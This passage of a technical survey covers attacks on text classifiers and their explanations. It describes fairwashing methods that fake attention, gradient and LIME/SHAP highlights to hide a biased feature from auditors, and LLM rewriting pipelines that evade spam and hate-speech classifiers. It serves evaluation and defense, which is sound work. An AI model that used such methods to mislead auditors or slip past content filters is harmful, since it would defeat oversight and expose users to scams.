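where $z \odot x$ is the text without its hidden words. Developers usually train the two parts together to get the label right. The selector could then simply keep the whole message, so training also includes a penalty. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use

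$$\lambda_1 \left| \frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} z_t - s \right| + \lambda_2 \sum_{t=2}^{l} |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

for a text of *l* words. The first term keeps the share of selected words close to a target *s*. The second counts the switches between kept and hidden words, which favors phrases. Four neighboring words in the middle of a message cause two switches, while four separate ones cause eight.

The predictor receives only the selected words, so no other word can contribute to its output. LIME and gradients, by contrast, can only estimate which words a model used. Added text may also do less harm. If a scammer adds "I viewed the flat yesterday and the owner seemed very honest" and the selector skips that sentence, the predictor receives the same words as before.

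However, the selector still reads the whole message, so the new sentence can get selected or change which other words the selector picks. Selection therefore moves part of the problem from the predictor to the selector.

### Tests with added sentences

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) compared two select-then-predict models, VIB and SPECTRA, with an ordinary BERT that reads the full text. The five tasks were checking claims against a passage (FEVER), judging answers to questions (MultiRC), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), and rating the appearance of beers and the cleanliness of hotels from reviews.

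They added one sentence to each test text: random words, a random sentence from Wikipedia, or a misleading sentence written for the task. For a positive beer review, the misleading sentence might be "The tea looks horrible." The first two kinds lowered every model's score by only one or two points. The table shows scores before and after adding the misleading sentence, averaged over placing it at the start and at the end. Scores are percentages of all test texts, except for SQuAD, which uses F1.

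| Task | Ordinary BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the select-then-predict models lost fewer points than BERT on four of the five tasks. But these models often started lower, and the final score matters more to someone building a classifier. Both select-then-predict models finished far ahead of BERT on the beer reviews, and VIB finished ahead on FEVER. The three models were almost level on MultiRC, and BERT did best on SQuAD and the hotel reviews.

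The hotel result shows that an attack can make the selector pick words from the added text. When Chen and colleagues added sentences such as "My car is dirty", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time for "dirty" and "clean", and 50% of the time for "old" and "new". The selector had apparently learned to pick words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. In the beer reviews, VIB selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. As in the hotel reviews, a selector in the rental website's filter might pick "honest" from the scammer's added sentence, because that kind of word matters in such messages.

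The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, adding it to the end of the passage lowered VIB's score from 77.1 to 72.1, while adding it to the beginning lowered the score to 40.9.

These attacks are also fairly weak, because Chen and colleagues wrote the sentences without using the models. They expected a strong gradient-based attack to break all the models. They tested only added text, since a selector can ignore an extra sentence but cannot undo a substitution. If a scammer replaces "deposit" with "retainer", the selector may not pass "retainer" on, and if it does, the predictor still has to recognize it.

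### Training the selector to skip added text

On FEVER, Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for choosing them. This raised VIB's accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost the same as its accuracy on unaltered passages. When the misleading sentence came first, the share of passages in which VIB selected it fell from 56% to 9%. The Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the passages, while the misleading ones closely resembled the claims, so the selector learned something more general than avoiding Wikipedia. The rental website could train its selector the same way, using sentences from unrelated messages.

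On SQuAD, training the selector on rationales marked by people raised VIB's score on unaltered passages from 77.1 to 86.5, but under attack VIB scored 56.5 with or without this training. On FEVER, the version trained on these rationales selected the misleading sentence in 88% of passages, compared with 56% for the version trained without them. This is probably because the misleading sentences share many words with the claims, as do the sentences that people mark as evidence.

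*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presents AT-BMC, a model that classifies the whole text and then marks a rationale for the predicted label. Words outside the rationale may therefore still have influenced the prediction. During training, a program changes names, places and numbers, but only outside the words that people marked as evidence, which avoids edits that change the correct label. The training also shifts the word vectors, as FreeLB does.

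These two kinds of adversarial training raised accuracy on film reviews from 93.1% to 94.0%, and the F1 score for agreement with the human marks from 47.7 to 50.6. On MultiRC, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.7%. Human marks are expensive, but the F1 score was still above 40 with only 5% of them.

The evidence that AT-BMC resists attacks is much weaker. Li and colleagues attacked 100 reviews with PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms. They report that it succeeded on 96.7% of the texts that an ordinary BERT had classified correctly, but on only 26.9% of those that AT-BMC had. They also report that AT-BMC classified 38 of the 100 reviews correctly under attack. The 26.9% and the 38 can both be right only if AT-BMC classified just 52 reviews correctly before the attack, and the results for TextFooler and a third attack imply the same number. That is hard to reconcile with its 94% accuracy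 on the full test set. An accuracy of 52% is also close to guessing, and a classifier that gave nearly every review the same label would score about 50% and be very hard to attack.

Li and colleagues did not test whether the marked rationales withstand an attack. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) tested this on other rationale models. Its trigger words made the models select meaningless words as rationales without changing the label. Training that protected the labels did little to protect the rationales.

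### Highlights that the builder has manipulated

A dishonest builder has more options than a scammer. Suppose the filter flags messages partly because the sender has a foreign name, but the builder wants the highlights to show only words like "deposit". Researchers call this kind of concealment fairwashing, and they have shown how to do it for most common kinds of highlights.

Attention weights are the easiest to manipulate. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added a penalty to the training loss:

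$$-\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of attention weights, which add up to 1, and *m* marks the words the builder wants to hide. The penalty is 0.69$\lambda$ if those words get half of the attention and 0.001$\lambda$ if they get 0.1%.

They tested this on short biographies of physicians and surgeons. They had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender would help a model tell the professions apart. An LSTM reached 96.4% accuracy with words like "she" and "Mr." in the text and 93.3% without them. The penalty reduced the attention on those words from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

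Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies for each version. With the original attention weights, they thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they thought it had influenced none, and they rated those highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). The group was small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

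The LSTM could still use gender because it mixes information from neighboring words before it applies attention, so its vector for "practices" in "Ms. X practices medicine" can carry information about "Ms." A simpler model without this mixing learned much longer vectors for the hidden words, so even a tiny attention weight had a large effect.

Gradients can be falsified too, even though they depend on the whole network. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* by adding the output of a second, smaller network to that of the original model. They trained the second network, called a facade, to favor no label but to have very steep gradients at words they chose. This is possible because a function can have steep slopes even if its values barely change. For example, 0.001 sin(10,000*x*) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10.

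On film-review sentences, the combined model gave the same label as the original BERT 99% of the time. A common word such as "the" or "of" had the highest gradient score in 13.9% of sentences before the manipulation and in 97.2% after it. Wang and colleagues also describe how to interweave the two networks so that an auditor inspecting the parameters would have trouble spotting the facade.

The facade had little effect on integrated gradients, with the share at 10.0% both before and after, because the ups and downs of a ripple largely cancel out in the average. But when the researchers also trained the original model to have small gradients, the share rose to 46.7%. LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so a facade doesn't affect them. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model with several methods that are as different as possible.

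A builder can also fool LIME and SHAP by having a harmless second model answer the altered copies they use to test a classifier. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with tables of personal data. One of their classifiers predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, using only race. A detector trained on real records and altered copies sent the inputs it judged real to this classifier and the rest to a second model, which used an unrelated feature.

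LIME then ranked the unrelated feature first for every test defendant, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. Fooling SHAP changed 9% of the real decisions because the detector mistook some real records for copies, while fooling LIME changed none. The LIME attack needed an accurate detector, with an F1 score above about 0.8. That is probably easy to achieve for text, because messages with random words missing look unlike anything people write.

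### Defenses for LIME and SHAP

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for altered copies that get suspicious labels. For each copy, their method finds the most similar real cases. With $d_{\text{same}}$ as the typical distance to those with the same label as the copy and $d_{\text{other}}$ as the distance to those with the other label, the copy's score is

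$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

If the distances are 3 and 1, the score is 0.75, which is normal. If they are 1 and 3, it is 0.25, which suggests that a different model may have produced the output. An auditor can detect an attack by comparing the scores of real cases with those of copies. The auditor can also discard low-scoring copies and make new ones until there are enough for an explanation.

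On three collections of personal data, this brought race and gender back into the explanations, and the detector caught every attack without a false alarm. Any detection threshold between 0 and 0.12 would have worked for SHAP, but LIME needed one between 0.11 and 0.12, which an auditor facing an unknown system could not know.

Other defenses make the copies look more like real data. Carmichael and Scheirer describe versions of SHAP and LIME that do this. One of them needs an expert to write rules for what counts as realistic. For messages, a language model could fill the gaps that LIME leaves, although the explanation would then depend partly on the words that model adds.

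Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. In their tests, this exposed the hidden feature more reliably than either method alone. However, they used detectors trained to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and none designed to fool the combination. Multiplying also fails when an attack reduces the LIME score for race to zero, as happened in one of Slack and colleagues' examples, because the product is then zero regardless of the SHAP score.

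All of these experiments used tables of data, so they show little about how well the defenses would work on messages. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), researchers have proposed several ways to detect fairwashing but cannot eliminate it completely. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations added afterward and doesn't inspect the model. It also describes a way to show auditors and the people affected different LIME explanations of the same decision, so auditors should run the explanation software themselves.

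### What selecting first prevents

A builder can change a model's attention weights, gradients and LIME scores while barely changing its predictions. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the highlighted words, so it cannot use a foreign name that was not highlighted. An auditor can pass the highlighted words to the predictor and check that it returns the same label.

Voting over masked copies has a similar advantage. EnsembleSHAP reuses the classifier's votes to explain a prediction, so it sends no separate audit queries that a deceptive system could detect.

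But the selector in a select-then-predict model can still use the foreign name. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that the selector may in effect classify the message first and then choose words that lead the predictor to the same label. In that case, the highlights don't explain the real decision, which was made before they were chosen.

### How the selected words can carry the label

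Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, give a simple example of such a leak. Their selector passes on the first word of a text if it is positive and the first two if it is negative. The same trick would work in the rental website's filter:

| Message | Selector's hidden label | Words passed on | Predictor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the deposit today or lose the flat. | Scam | deposit | Scam |
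| You can pay the deposit after the viewing. | Ordinary | deposit, viewing | Ordinary |

The predictor has learned to predict "scam" when it receives one word and "ordinary" when it receives two. It would also predict "scam" if it received only the word "viewing". A reviewer who sees "deposit" highlighted in the first message would find the explanation convincing, though the word itself had no effect on the predictor. The selector may have based its hidden label on the sender's name.

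A selector can still leak the label through its choice of words when the number of selected words is fixed. A selector that picks three words from a 20-word message has 1,140 possible choices, and it needs only two distinguishable kinds of choice to pass on a binary label. Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version that always picks the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the hidden label, so its highlights would look sensible in almost every text.

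Leaks can also arise by accident. Liu and colleagues show a positive beer review from which the selector picked only a full stop. If the selector happens to pick full stops more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the selector for picking more of them.

In one experiment, a selector chose 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorized many of the fragments and that the 95% overstates the problem.

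### Closing the leak

Liu and colleagues add a third network that picks words to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of praise, this network can pick full stops from negative reviews. Training then teaches the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it receives such words. On six text collections, this method outperformed other recent rationale models and matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method helps honest builders, but dishonest ones can leave out the third network.

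Training the two parts separately also reduces the risk, as *What to Learn, and How* (2021) notes. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* proposes a method that does this, called FRESH. According to *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022), FRESH takes the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring phrase from an attribution method and trains a new classifier on those alone. The two parts cannot develop a code together, but the attributions come from a model that has read the whole message, so they can still depend on the message's label, much as in Zheng and colleagues' disguised version.

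The safest selector is not trained on the task. For example, the rental website could write a fixed rule that sends the classifier every sentence mentioning money, dates or contact details. Such a rule cannot choose sentences based on a hidden "scam" label, but it will miss some evidence, and scammers may learn to word their messages to evade it.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose giving up the claim that the model selects words before it classifies the text. *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarizes their design, in which the model classifies the full text and then adds words to the rationale until those words alone are enough to produce the same label. Other words may also have influenced the decision.

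The same distinction applies to large language models. If a company asks a model for a label and supporting quotes in one request, the model reads the whole message and may not have based the label on the quotes. The company can instead make one request to pick quotes and a second to classify them without the rest of the message. Its software should check that every quote appears word for word in the message, because changed wording could otherwise pass a label to the second request. The choice of quotes could still do so.

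An auditor can test for such leaks by changing words that were not highlighted and running the whole system again. Suppose a message is flagged with only "deposit" and "today" highlighted, and replacing the sender's foreign name with a local one changes the label to "ordinary". The name then influenced the decision, even though the predictor never received it. The edited message looks like any other, so a builder would find it much harder to recognize as a test than a copy made by LIME.

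## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

Researchers usually test a new defense with existing attacks, which can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. For example, TextFooler stalls against a classifier that votes over randomly altered copies of the text, because single edits often leave the vote unchanged, but an attacker who knew about the vote would search differently.

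An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense, has to come after the defense is finished, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). If the developer changes the defense afterward, someone has to attack the new version too, because the changes may only protect against the attack already tried.

Research on image classifiers shows that adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defense, are hard to do well. Almost no published defense came with one in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defenses they examined. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense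 needs its own. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past all twelve published language model defenses they tested, in most cases with a success rate above 90%.

### The rules of the test

The perturbation set should be written down before anyone runs an attack. Otherwise the developer can declare a successful edit out of bounds afterward, or the tester can claim to have broken a guarantee the developer never made. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats an attack outside the stated set as useful research but not as a break of the defense. It also calls for writing down the attacker's goals and knowledge, as in the rental website's specification.

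The tester gets the model's parameters, the lists of substitutes, the number of random copies and every threshold. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by sending queries. The filter can therefore keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each message. The website's lists of substitutes don't qualify, because scammers can discover them by trying words, and changing them may mean retraining the model.

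### Averaging over the randomness

A randomized defense can give two answers to the same message. If an attack scores each edit on one random draw, it partly measures luck and may follow useless edits. The usual remedy is to average the correct label's score over *n* independent draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the defense's random choices:

$$\bar{F}(x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_{r_i}(x')$$

When a defense uses voting, the tester should average the base classifier's raw scores, as Zeng and colleagues did with RanMASK and SAFER. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) also recommend adding up scores to make comparisons between defenses fair.

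Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a randomized filter mislabels a certain scam 1% of the time, however the scam is worded. An attack that submits 100 rewordings then has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Moon and colleagues found that when they reran their randomized classifier on texts that had fooled it, most got the right label.

The tester should classify each successful text many more times with new random draws and report how often it gets through. A text that passes 60% of the time has beaten the defense, but one that passes 1% of the time matters only if the live filter lets scammers resend the same message.

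### Searching harder than the training did

A model can learn to resist only the attack that produced its training examples, so the test needs attacks that search differently. One is GAversary, a genetic search that Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) present in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. It keeps a group of altered texts, favors those closest to being misclassified, combines their word replacements and adds new ones. It uses word vectors to find replacements that fit the four words on either side. It chooses which words to replace at random instead of always starting with the most influential, so it's less likely to get stuck.

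The table compares GAversary with BAE and with A2T. Percentages are shares of all test texts.

| Texts and classifier | Clean accuracy | Under A2T | Under BAE | Under GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, CNN | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 77.9% | 38.6% | 25.0% | 7.0% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

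None of these classifiers had a defense, so the results show only that the choice of attack matters. They also exaggerate how much the genetic search contributes, because GAversary has no rule about parts of speech or sentence similarity. It changed 21% of the words in the reviews it used against BERT, compared with 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T. All three attacks swapped names, such as Melbourne for another Australian city, which makes a news item false. To compare the searches alone, a tester would give all of them the same substitutes and the same budget.

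Carlini and colleagues list several signs that a search for failures is too weak. Doubling its length turns up new failures, guided edits do no better than random ones, or an attack with access to gradients often fails on texts where an attack without them succeeds. An attack should also succeed every time when there is no limit on the changes. If the tester can replace every word of a scam and still can't get an "ordinary" label, the attack software probably has a bug.

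Different attacks break different texts, so the tester should run several and count a text as robust only if it survives them all. With *A* as the set of attacks and *a(x)* as the altered version that attack *a* produces, the accuracy to report for *n* texts is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y)} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x)) = y\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. An average over attacks can be very misleading. When Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel, they also attacked a model trained with FreeLB on 200 IMDB reviews. It kept 73.5% accuracy under CLARE and 73.0% under BAE-I, but only 10.0% under TextFooler and 6.0% under BERT-Attack, which asks BERT for replacement words. The average over these and a fifth attack is 42%. A scammer who can choose the attack leaves at most 6%.

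Limits on the attacker's search deserve the same suspicion. Li and colleagues capped each attack at 50 queries per word of text and let it change at most 10% of the words in IMDB reviews and 30% in AG News items. They argue that unlimited queries would be unfair to defenders, since almost no model stays accurate under a massive search. The caps are reasonable for ranking defenses, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to rely on one, because scammers don't have to observe them. Even with the caps, TextFooler cut an undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 19.1%, and adding adversarial examples to the training data raised accuracy under attack to only 38.6%.

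The computation required also limits these tests. Huang and colleagues used 100 random copies for each prediction and allowed 3,000 queries per text, so a single text could take 300,000 model calls. They counted texts on which the attack ran out of queries or time as robust.

### Checking the search on short texts

When messages are short, the tester can try every allowed change and measure how much an attack misses. If this full check finds 50 messages that some change can break, and the attack breaks 30 of them, the attack has missed 40%. In the typo experiment with the adversarially trained SST network, HotFlip found only about 8% of the sentences that the full check showed to be breakable.

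When even short texts have too many versions to test them all, Carlini and colleagues suggest building a model with a deliberate flaw and checking that the attack finds it. For example, the website could train a filter that ignores any message containing the word "viewing".

### Leaving the certified set

Scammers can make changes outside the perturbation set, so the tester next adds words and then rewrites whole messages. The tester should count insertions and paraphrases separately from the earlier attacks, since a filter may handle one inserted sentence well and still fail on free rewriting.

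Language models can now write these tests. Sultana and colleagues built a system in which one model explains the classifier's decision, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how similar the rewrite is to the original. The system uses the results to guide its next attempt, for up to eight rounds. In a simpler version, the rewriting model also does the planning. Both versions need only the classifier's label. The table shows their success rates against two language models used as classifiers, as a percentage of the harmful texts each classifier originally caught.

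| Texts | GPT-4o, full system | GPT-4o, simpler version | Llama-3-70B, full system | Llama-3-70B, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

An older attack asks a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without telling it why the classifier made its decision. It succeeded at most about 1% of the time, so feedback from the classifier seems to matter a great deal. Both classifiers are old by now, but a tester can also use a newer model for the rewriting.

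Sultana and colleagues also tried three defenses on the texts that had fooled the classifier. A check for unnatural wording, set to flag 1% of ordinary texts by mistake, missed 94–100% of the texts written against GPT-4o. A language model asked to spot the attack missed 92–100%. Paraphrasing each text before classifying it restored the right label for 22–40% of the spam texts but at most 10% of the others. The attack was not designed to get past any of these defenses. An adaptive test would run the search against the classifier and the paraphraser together, which would probably lower the 22–40% recovery rate for spam.

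The full system cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, so a test on 200 scams would cost about $14. At that price, the website could repeat the test after every change to the filter.

### Aiming at the label and the highlights together

Testing the label and the highlights separately can miss the attack that hurts a reviewer most, which changes the label while keeping the words responsible from being highlighted. The test has to search for attacks that do both at once.

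*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) shows what this involves for a different pair of outputs, a classifier's label and a detector's warning. Some websites run such a detector beside their classifier to warn moderators when someone seems to have altered a text to fool the classifier. The attack adds words that set off the detector while the classifier keeps giving the right label. Moderators then see a warning next to a correct decision and may stop trusting the detector.

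Across four collections of news and reviews, accuracy fell by an average of 62 points for one detector and 39 points for each of two others. The classifiers became slightly more accurate, because the attack tends to select additions that leave the correct label in place. Three people then looked at the classifier's and the detector's outputs and judged whether an attack was taking place. Their majority judgment matched the detector's on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of RedHerring texts.

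Rusert counts these warnings as false alarms even though someone had altered the texts, so "accuracy" has an unusual meaning here. The warnings waste as much of moderators' time as warnings about unaltered texts would.

Rusert's two defenses against RedHerring show why adaptive testing matters. The first ignores a detector's warning if the classifier is more than about 90% confident. On existing RedHerring texts from AG News, it raised one detector's accuracy from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. Rusert didn't rerun the attack against this check, so accuracy could be lower against an attacker who knows about it. For the second defense, he trained another detector on RedHerring texts and then attacked the new version. Its accuracy under attack rose only from 3–11% to 12–16%.

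For the message filter, the joint search looks for an altered scam *x'* that meets two conditions:

$$f(x') = \text{ordinary} \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \cap H(x') = \varnothing$$

*H(x')* is the set of highlighted words, and *C(x')* is the set of changed words that caused the error. The tester can find the words in *C(x')* by restoring the changed words one at a time. If restoring a word brings back the "scam" label, that word was responsible. If no single word brings it back, the tester restores pairs.

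EnsembleSHAP has not yet been tested against an attack that targets the label and the highlights together. Suppose an attack on 200 scams that targets only the label changes 40 of them to "ordinary", but the highlights show a word responsible for the change in 30 of those. The other ten would get past both the filter and a supervisor. A joint attack might change only 28 labels but leave a responsible word highlighted in just eight, so 20 scams would get past both. The joint attack is weaker by the usual measure, the number of labels changed, but twice as many scams get through.

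The tester should run a third search that changes the highlights but keeps the "scam" label, because misleading highlights might lead a reviewer to dismiss a correctly flagged message. A defense can do well against one of these searches and badly against another, so the tester should report a separate result for each.

### Checking that the meaning survived

The last step is for people to check the rewritten texts, because similarity scores from a program can be badly wrong, especially when the same language model rewrites the text and judges the result. Sultana and colleagues read through their successful texts and found that many of those Llama produced with the simpler version of the system kept only fragments of the original, though Llama had scored them as highly similar. This may explain why that version seemed to beat the full system on spam. Hateful texts had often become milder,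 and spam often had a placeholder in place of the link or phone number.

If an attack gets a spam message past the classifier by removing its link, the attack is less successful than the table suggests, because the classifier might catch the message once the spammer puts the link back. The tester should therefore restore details like this before classifying the text again.

Readers should see the successful attack texts mixed with unaltered messages, without being told which are which. For a rental scam, they need to judge whether each message asks for money before a viewing. Overall similarity to the original matters less, because a scam can still work after an attacker changes its tone and most of its words.

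If readers reject an altered text, the attack should continue searching from that text. Most attacks stop at the first wrong label, so they can produce a garbled text and miss a readable one that a longer search would find. Suppose an attack changes the label of 60 out of 200 messages and readers accept 42 of the altered texts. The success rate is then at least 21%. The tester can't count the other 18 messages as robust until the attack has tried them again and failed.

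### What the numbers can prove

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If an attack works on a share *p* of messages, it fails on 200 independently chosen ones with probability $(1-p)^{200}$. The largest *p* that still gives such a result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

If an attack fails in all 200 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about three scams a day would succeed on a website that received 200 a day. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit, so ruling out a success rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

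The trials have to be independent. Fifty rewordings of each of four scams make 200 texts, but they are weak evidence of how the defense would handle a fifth scam. The calculation also applies only to the attack the tester ran, and a stronger attack may succeed far more often.

Small samples also make defenses hard to compare. Under attack by TextFooler, AdaptDel classified 48.5% of 200 IMDB reviews correctly and CERT-ED classified 53.0% correctly. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so we can't tell from this test which defense is better.

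Certified accuracy has a different limit, because an attacker can't necessarily break every text that lacks a certificate. A certified accuracy of 74% leaves 26% of texts without a guaranteed correct label. Jia and colleagues' CNN misclassified about 19% of the reviews before any attack, and the genetic attack caused errors on roughly another 6%. Just under 1% survived the attack but had no certificate, and more searching could change the result only for that last group. This calculation requires certified accuracy to be a percentage of all texts, which S-GBT's 90.7% was not.

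### Which defenses have faced such a test

The table lists the evidence from adaptive tests for the main kinds of defense. Accuracies are shares of all tested texts, and attack success rates are shares of the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. "None found" means that no published adaptive test was found.

| Defense | Adaptive test | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
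| Adversarial training with word substitutions (A2T) | Partly: standard attacks searched against the finished model | Its developers, Yoo and Qi; outsiders, Altinisik and colleagues | TextFooler succeeded on 66.0% of IMDB reviews in the developers' test and 86.5% in the outside test |
| Training with shifted word vectors (FreeLB) | Partly: standard attacks searched against the finished model | Outsiders, Huang and colleagues | IMDB accuracy fell from 94.0% to 6.0% under BERT-Attack |
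| Interval bounds | Partly: a genetic search within the lists; none found for insertions or paraphrase | Their developers, Jia and colleagues | 75.0% accuracy under attack, 74.2% certified |
| Voting over synonyms (SAFER) | Yes: averaged scores instead of votes | Developers of a rival defense, Zeng and colleagues | AG News accuracy of 26.1%, compared with 78.6% when TextFooler saw votes |
| Voting over masked copies (RanMASK) | Yes: averaged scores instead of votes | Its developers, Zeng and colleagues | AG News accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 51.9% when TextFooler saw votes |
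| Voting over shortened copies (CERT-ED, AdaptDel) | None found | Their developers, Huang and colleagues, with standard attacks | AdaptDel's IMDB accuracy fell from 86.0% to 48.5% under TextFooler |
| Training for stable highlights (FAR) | Partly: the same attack as in training | Its developers, Ivankay and colleagues | Attribution similarity of 0.65 on cancer abstracts, compared with 0.06 without a defense |
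| Highlights from votes (EnsembleSHAP) | None found | Its developers, Wang and Jia, with attacks on the label only | 29–84% of TextFooler's altered words among the top ten |
| Selecting words before classifying (VIB, SPECTRA) | None found | Chen and colleagues, with sentences written without the models | VIB fell from 94.0% to 59.3% on hotel reviews |
| Detectors of altered text | Yes: an attack designed for detectors | An outsider, Rusert | Accuracy fell by 39–62 points on average |
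| Filters and paraphrasing for language-model classifiers | None found | Sultana and colleagues, with texts written without the defenses in mind | Both filters missed at least 92% of attacks on GPT-4o |

The tests labeled "partly" vary widely in strength. After adversarial training, a model works like any other classifier, so a standard attack on it already exploits most of what an attacker could know about the defense. Testing a voting defense requires an adapted attack, such as one that searches using averaged scores. Nobody seems to have published such a test for CERT-ED or AdaptDel, so their accuracy under attack could be much lower than the table shows, though never below their certified accuracy for edits within the budget.

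Test results can also depend on the tester's interests. Developers have little reason to spend months trying to break their own defense, or to tune a rival's defense well when testing it. A builder who plans to rely on any of these defenses should budget for a new test on their own messages, run by someone who gains nothing if the defense holds.
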